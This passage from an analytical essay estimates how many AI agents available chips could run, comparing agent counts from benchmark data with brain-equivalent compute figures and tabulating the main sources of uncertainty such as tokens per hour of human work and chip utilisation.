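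Comparing these figures with the brain method requires the number of chips, which can be inferred from a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 supported 57.5 agents on this test. NVIDIA, which makes the chip, says the test ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and required 20 or 60 tokens a second for each agent. If Li and Bye used the 57.5 figure, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s.

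A GB300 has about 2.5 times the peak FLOP/s of an H100, so 33 million of them equal about 83 million H100s, or 8.3×10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That total is plausible but a little low. Companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and if sales grew 2.5-fold each year, they would sell about 130 million from 2025 through 2027. The conversion is approximate because Li and Bye matched chips by memory, and some chips have more FLOP/s per gigabyte than a GB300.

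The table divides the 8.3×10^22 FLOP/s among agents and among brains.

| What the chips run | Number at once | Peak FLOP/s for each |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier agents, low estimate | 33 million | 2.5×10^15 |
| Frontier agents, high estimate | 171 million | 5×10^14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro agents | 1.9 billion | 4×10^13 |
| Brains at 10^13 FLOP/s | 8.3 billion | 10^13 |
| Brains at 10^15 FLOP/s | 83 million | 10^15 |
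| Brains at 10^17 FLOP/s | 830,000 | 10^17 |

The brain counts are based on the chips' peak performance, while the agent counts already allow for the limits of real hardware. The apparent near-exact match between the number of frontier agents and the brain count at 10^15 FLOP/s is therefore a coincidence. At 10% utilisation, the chips would match 830 million brains at 10^13 FLOP/s, 8.3 million at 10^15 and 83,000 at 10^17. The count at 10^15 would then be between a twentieth and a quarter of the number of frontier agents.

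At the same 10% utilisation, each frontier agent gets 5×10^13 to 2.5×10^14 delivered FLOP/s, and each DeepSeek agent gets about 4×10^12. The low end of the frontier range matches the figure that Epoch AI's 2025 median implied for one of OpenAI's workers. This agreement is encouraging because one calculation started from OpenAI's compute and the other from memory shipments. But it is only rough, because the 10% utilisation is an assumption and one agent may not do the work of one person.

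The peak FLOP/s per agent also depends heavily on the chip. On the Artificial Analysis test, an H200 supported only 1.4 agents. An H200 has about the same peak FLOP/s as an H100, so each agent took up about 7×10^14 FLOP/s of peak capacity, 16 times as much as on a GB300. An analyst who measured only H200s would have predicted far too few agents for newer chips.

Companies may not want to run all the agents that their chips could support. Li and Bye calculated that if just a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold annually. Demand would have to grow faster than that, prices would have to fall, or some of the chips would be used for something else.

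### How much work an agent does

Li and Bye compare agents with full-time employees by hours alone. They note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the agents' work varies.

METR's tasks give a rough idea of how much speed could matter. At 20 to 60 tokens a second, a model that needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do a person's hour of work would take between 28 minutes and 14 hours. One agent could therefore do the work of anywhere from a fourteenth of a person to two people. If that held for the frontier agents, the estimate of 140 million to 720 million employees would widen to between 10 million and over 1.5 billion. The token counts are for GPT-5, and newer models may need fewer.

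What counts as one agent isn't always clear either. Mujtaba reports that each session in the Artificial Analysis test has many turns, in which the model reasons and uses tools. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that an agent in sessions like these often starts several short-lived sub-agents. An analyst could count the whole session as one worker or count each sub-agent as an additional worker, so the same computation could give different totals.

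### Tokens and thoughts

Every time an agent uses a tool, the software sends the model the whole session so far along with the new result. If each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the session contains 100,000 tokens, but the model receives about 5 million in total. A person who thinks 240,000 tokens' worth of words in a day doesn't go back through all the earlier ones before each new thought.

The chips don't repeat all the arithmetic for those 5 million tokens. SemiAnalysis explains that they can read most of the earlier text from the KV cache, and that the cached share grows as the session continues. Multiplying every token by 2 FLOP per active parameter would therefore greatly overstate the computation. Reading the cache still uses memory, which may be what limits the number of agents.

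Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, while people used 1.4 trillion. The agents were mostly rereading text, so these figures don't show that they did five times as much work as people.

Meta's token use shows how much a worker count can depend on which tokens are counted. Epoch AI cites a report that the company's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million a day each. At 240,000 tokens per human day, a rate based on the speed of human thought, that would equal about 100 digital workers per employee. But most of those tokens were probably input. If the models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, each employee got about 900,000 tokens of output a day, which would equal about four workers at the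 same rate. Based on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on METR's tasks, that output would equal between a tenth of a worker and slightly more than one.

The count for OpenAI has the same problem. Epoch AI derived a figure of 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day from OpenAI's compute. A model does roughly as much arithmetic to read a new token as to write one, so that figure would include what users typed and any documents they attached. Counting only the tokens the models wrote would give fewer workers.

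The number of tokens that matches a person's thinking also varies by task. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text using far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest, but on harder work it may write long chains of reasoning and abandon several attempts. Epoch AI therefore didn't rely on either of its two measures alone.

Both measures apply only to tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI warned that its 7 million AI workers could not take over 7 million people's jobs, because AI can't do every part of those jobs, however much compute it uses. Models have since become much more capable, but Stewart reports that in October 2026 frontier models still could not automate AI research and development on Epoch AI's InnovationEval benchmark.

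The brain method avoids this restriction only by assuming that human-level AI already exists. Its counts therefore describe a different situation from the agent counts, so both could be right even where they differ.

### The uncertainties that replace the brain's

The table shows the main sources of uncertainty in counts based on running models.

| Source of uncertainty | Range | Orders of magnitude |
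|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's active parameters | 50 billion to 300 billion | 0.8 |
| Tokens that match an hour of human work | 30,000 to 1 million | 1.5 |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 0.8 |
| OpenAI's total compute in October 2025 | 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 0.2 |
| Length of input (Kimi K2.6) | 20 billion to 500 million output tokens a second | 1.6 |
| Choice of frontier model in the 2026 study | 33 million to 171 million agents | 0.7 |
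| Choice of any model in the 2026 study | 33 million to 1.9 billion agents | 1.8 |

Adding up the whole column would count some uncertainties twice. Longer inputs lower utilisation, for example, and the last two rows overlap.

Only the first four rows matter for OpenAI. If they are independent 90% intervals and each quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve, their combined width is about 1.9 orders of magnitude. The number of tokens per hour accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance. Epoch AI's interval, from 400,000 to 300 million workers, is wider, at 2.9 orders of magnitude, perhaps partly because Epoch AI was also unsure how much a GPT-5 token was worth compared with a human one.

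By the same method, the brain-based count spans 4.1 orders of magnitude when the brain range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's interval is narrower by a factor of about 16, but its highest worker count is still 750 times its lowest.

Much of the remaining uncertainty would be easy to reduce. OpenAI knows how many parameters GPT-5 has and how heavily it uses its chips. Whoever runs the agents chooses between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and can test which one does the job. The number of tokens per hour of human work is harder to determine, because it differs between tasks and changes with each new model. But researchers can measure it by giving people and models the same work, as METR does with software, whereas no comparable experiment can yet settle how many FLOP/s match a brain.
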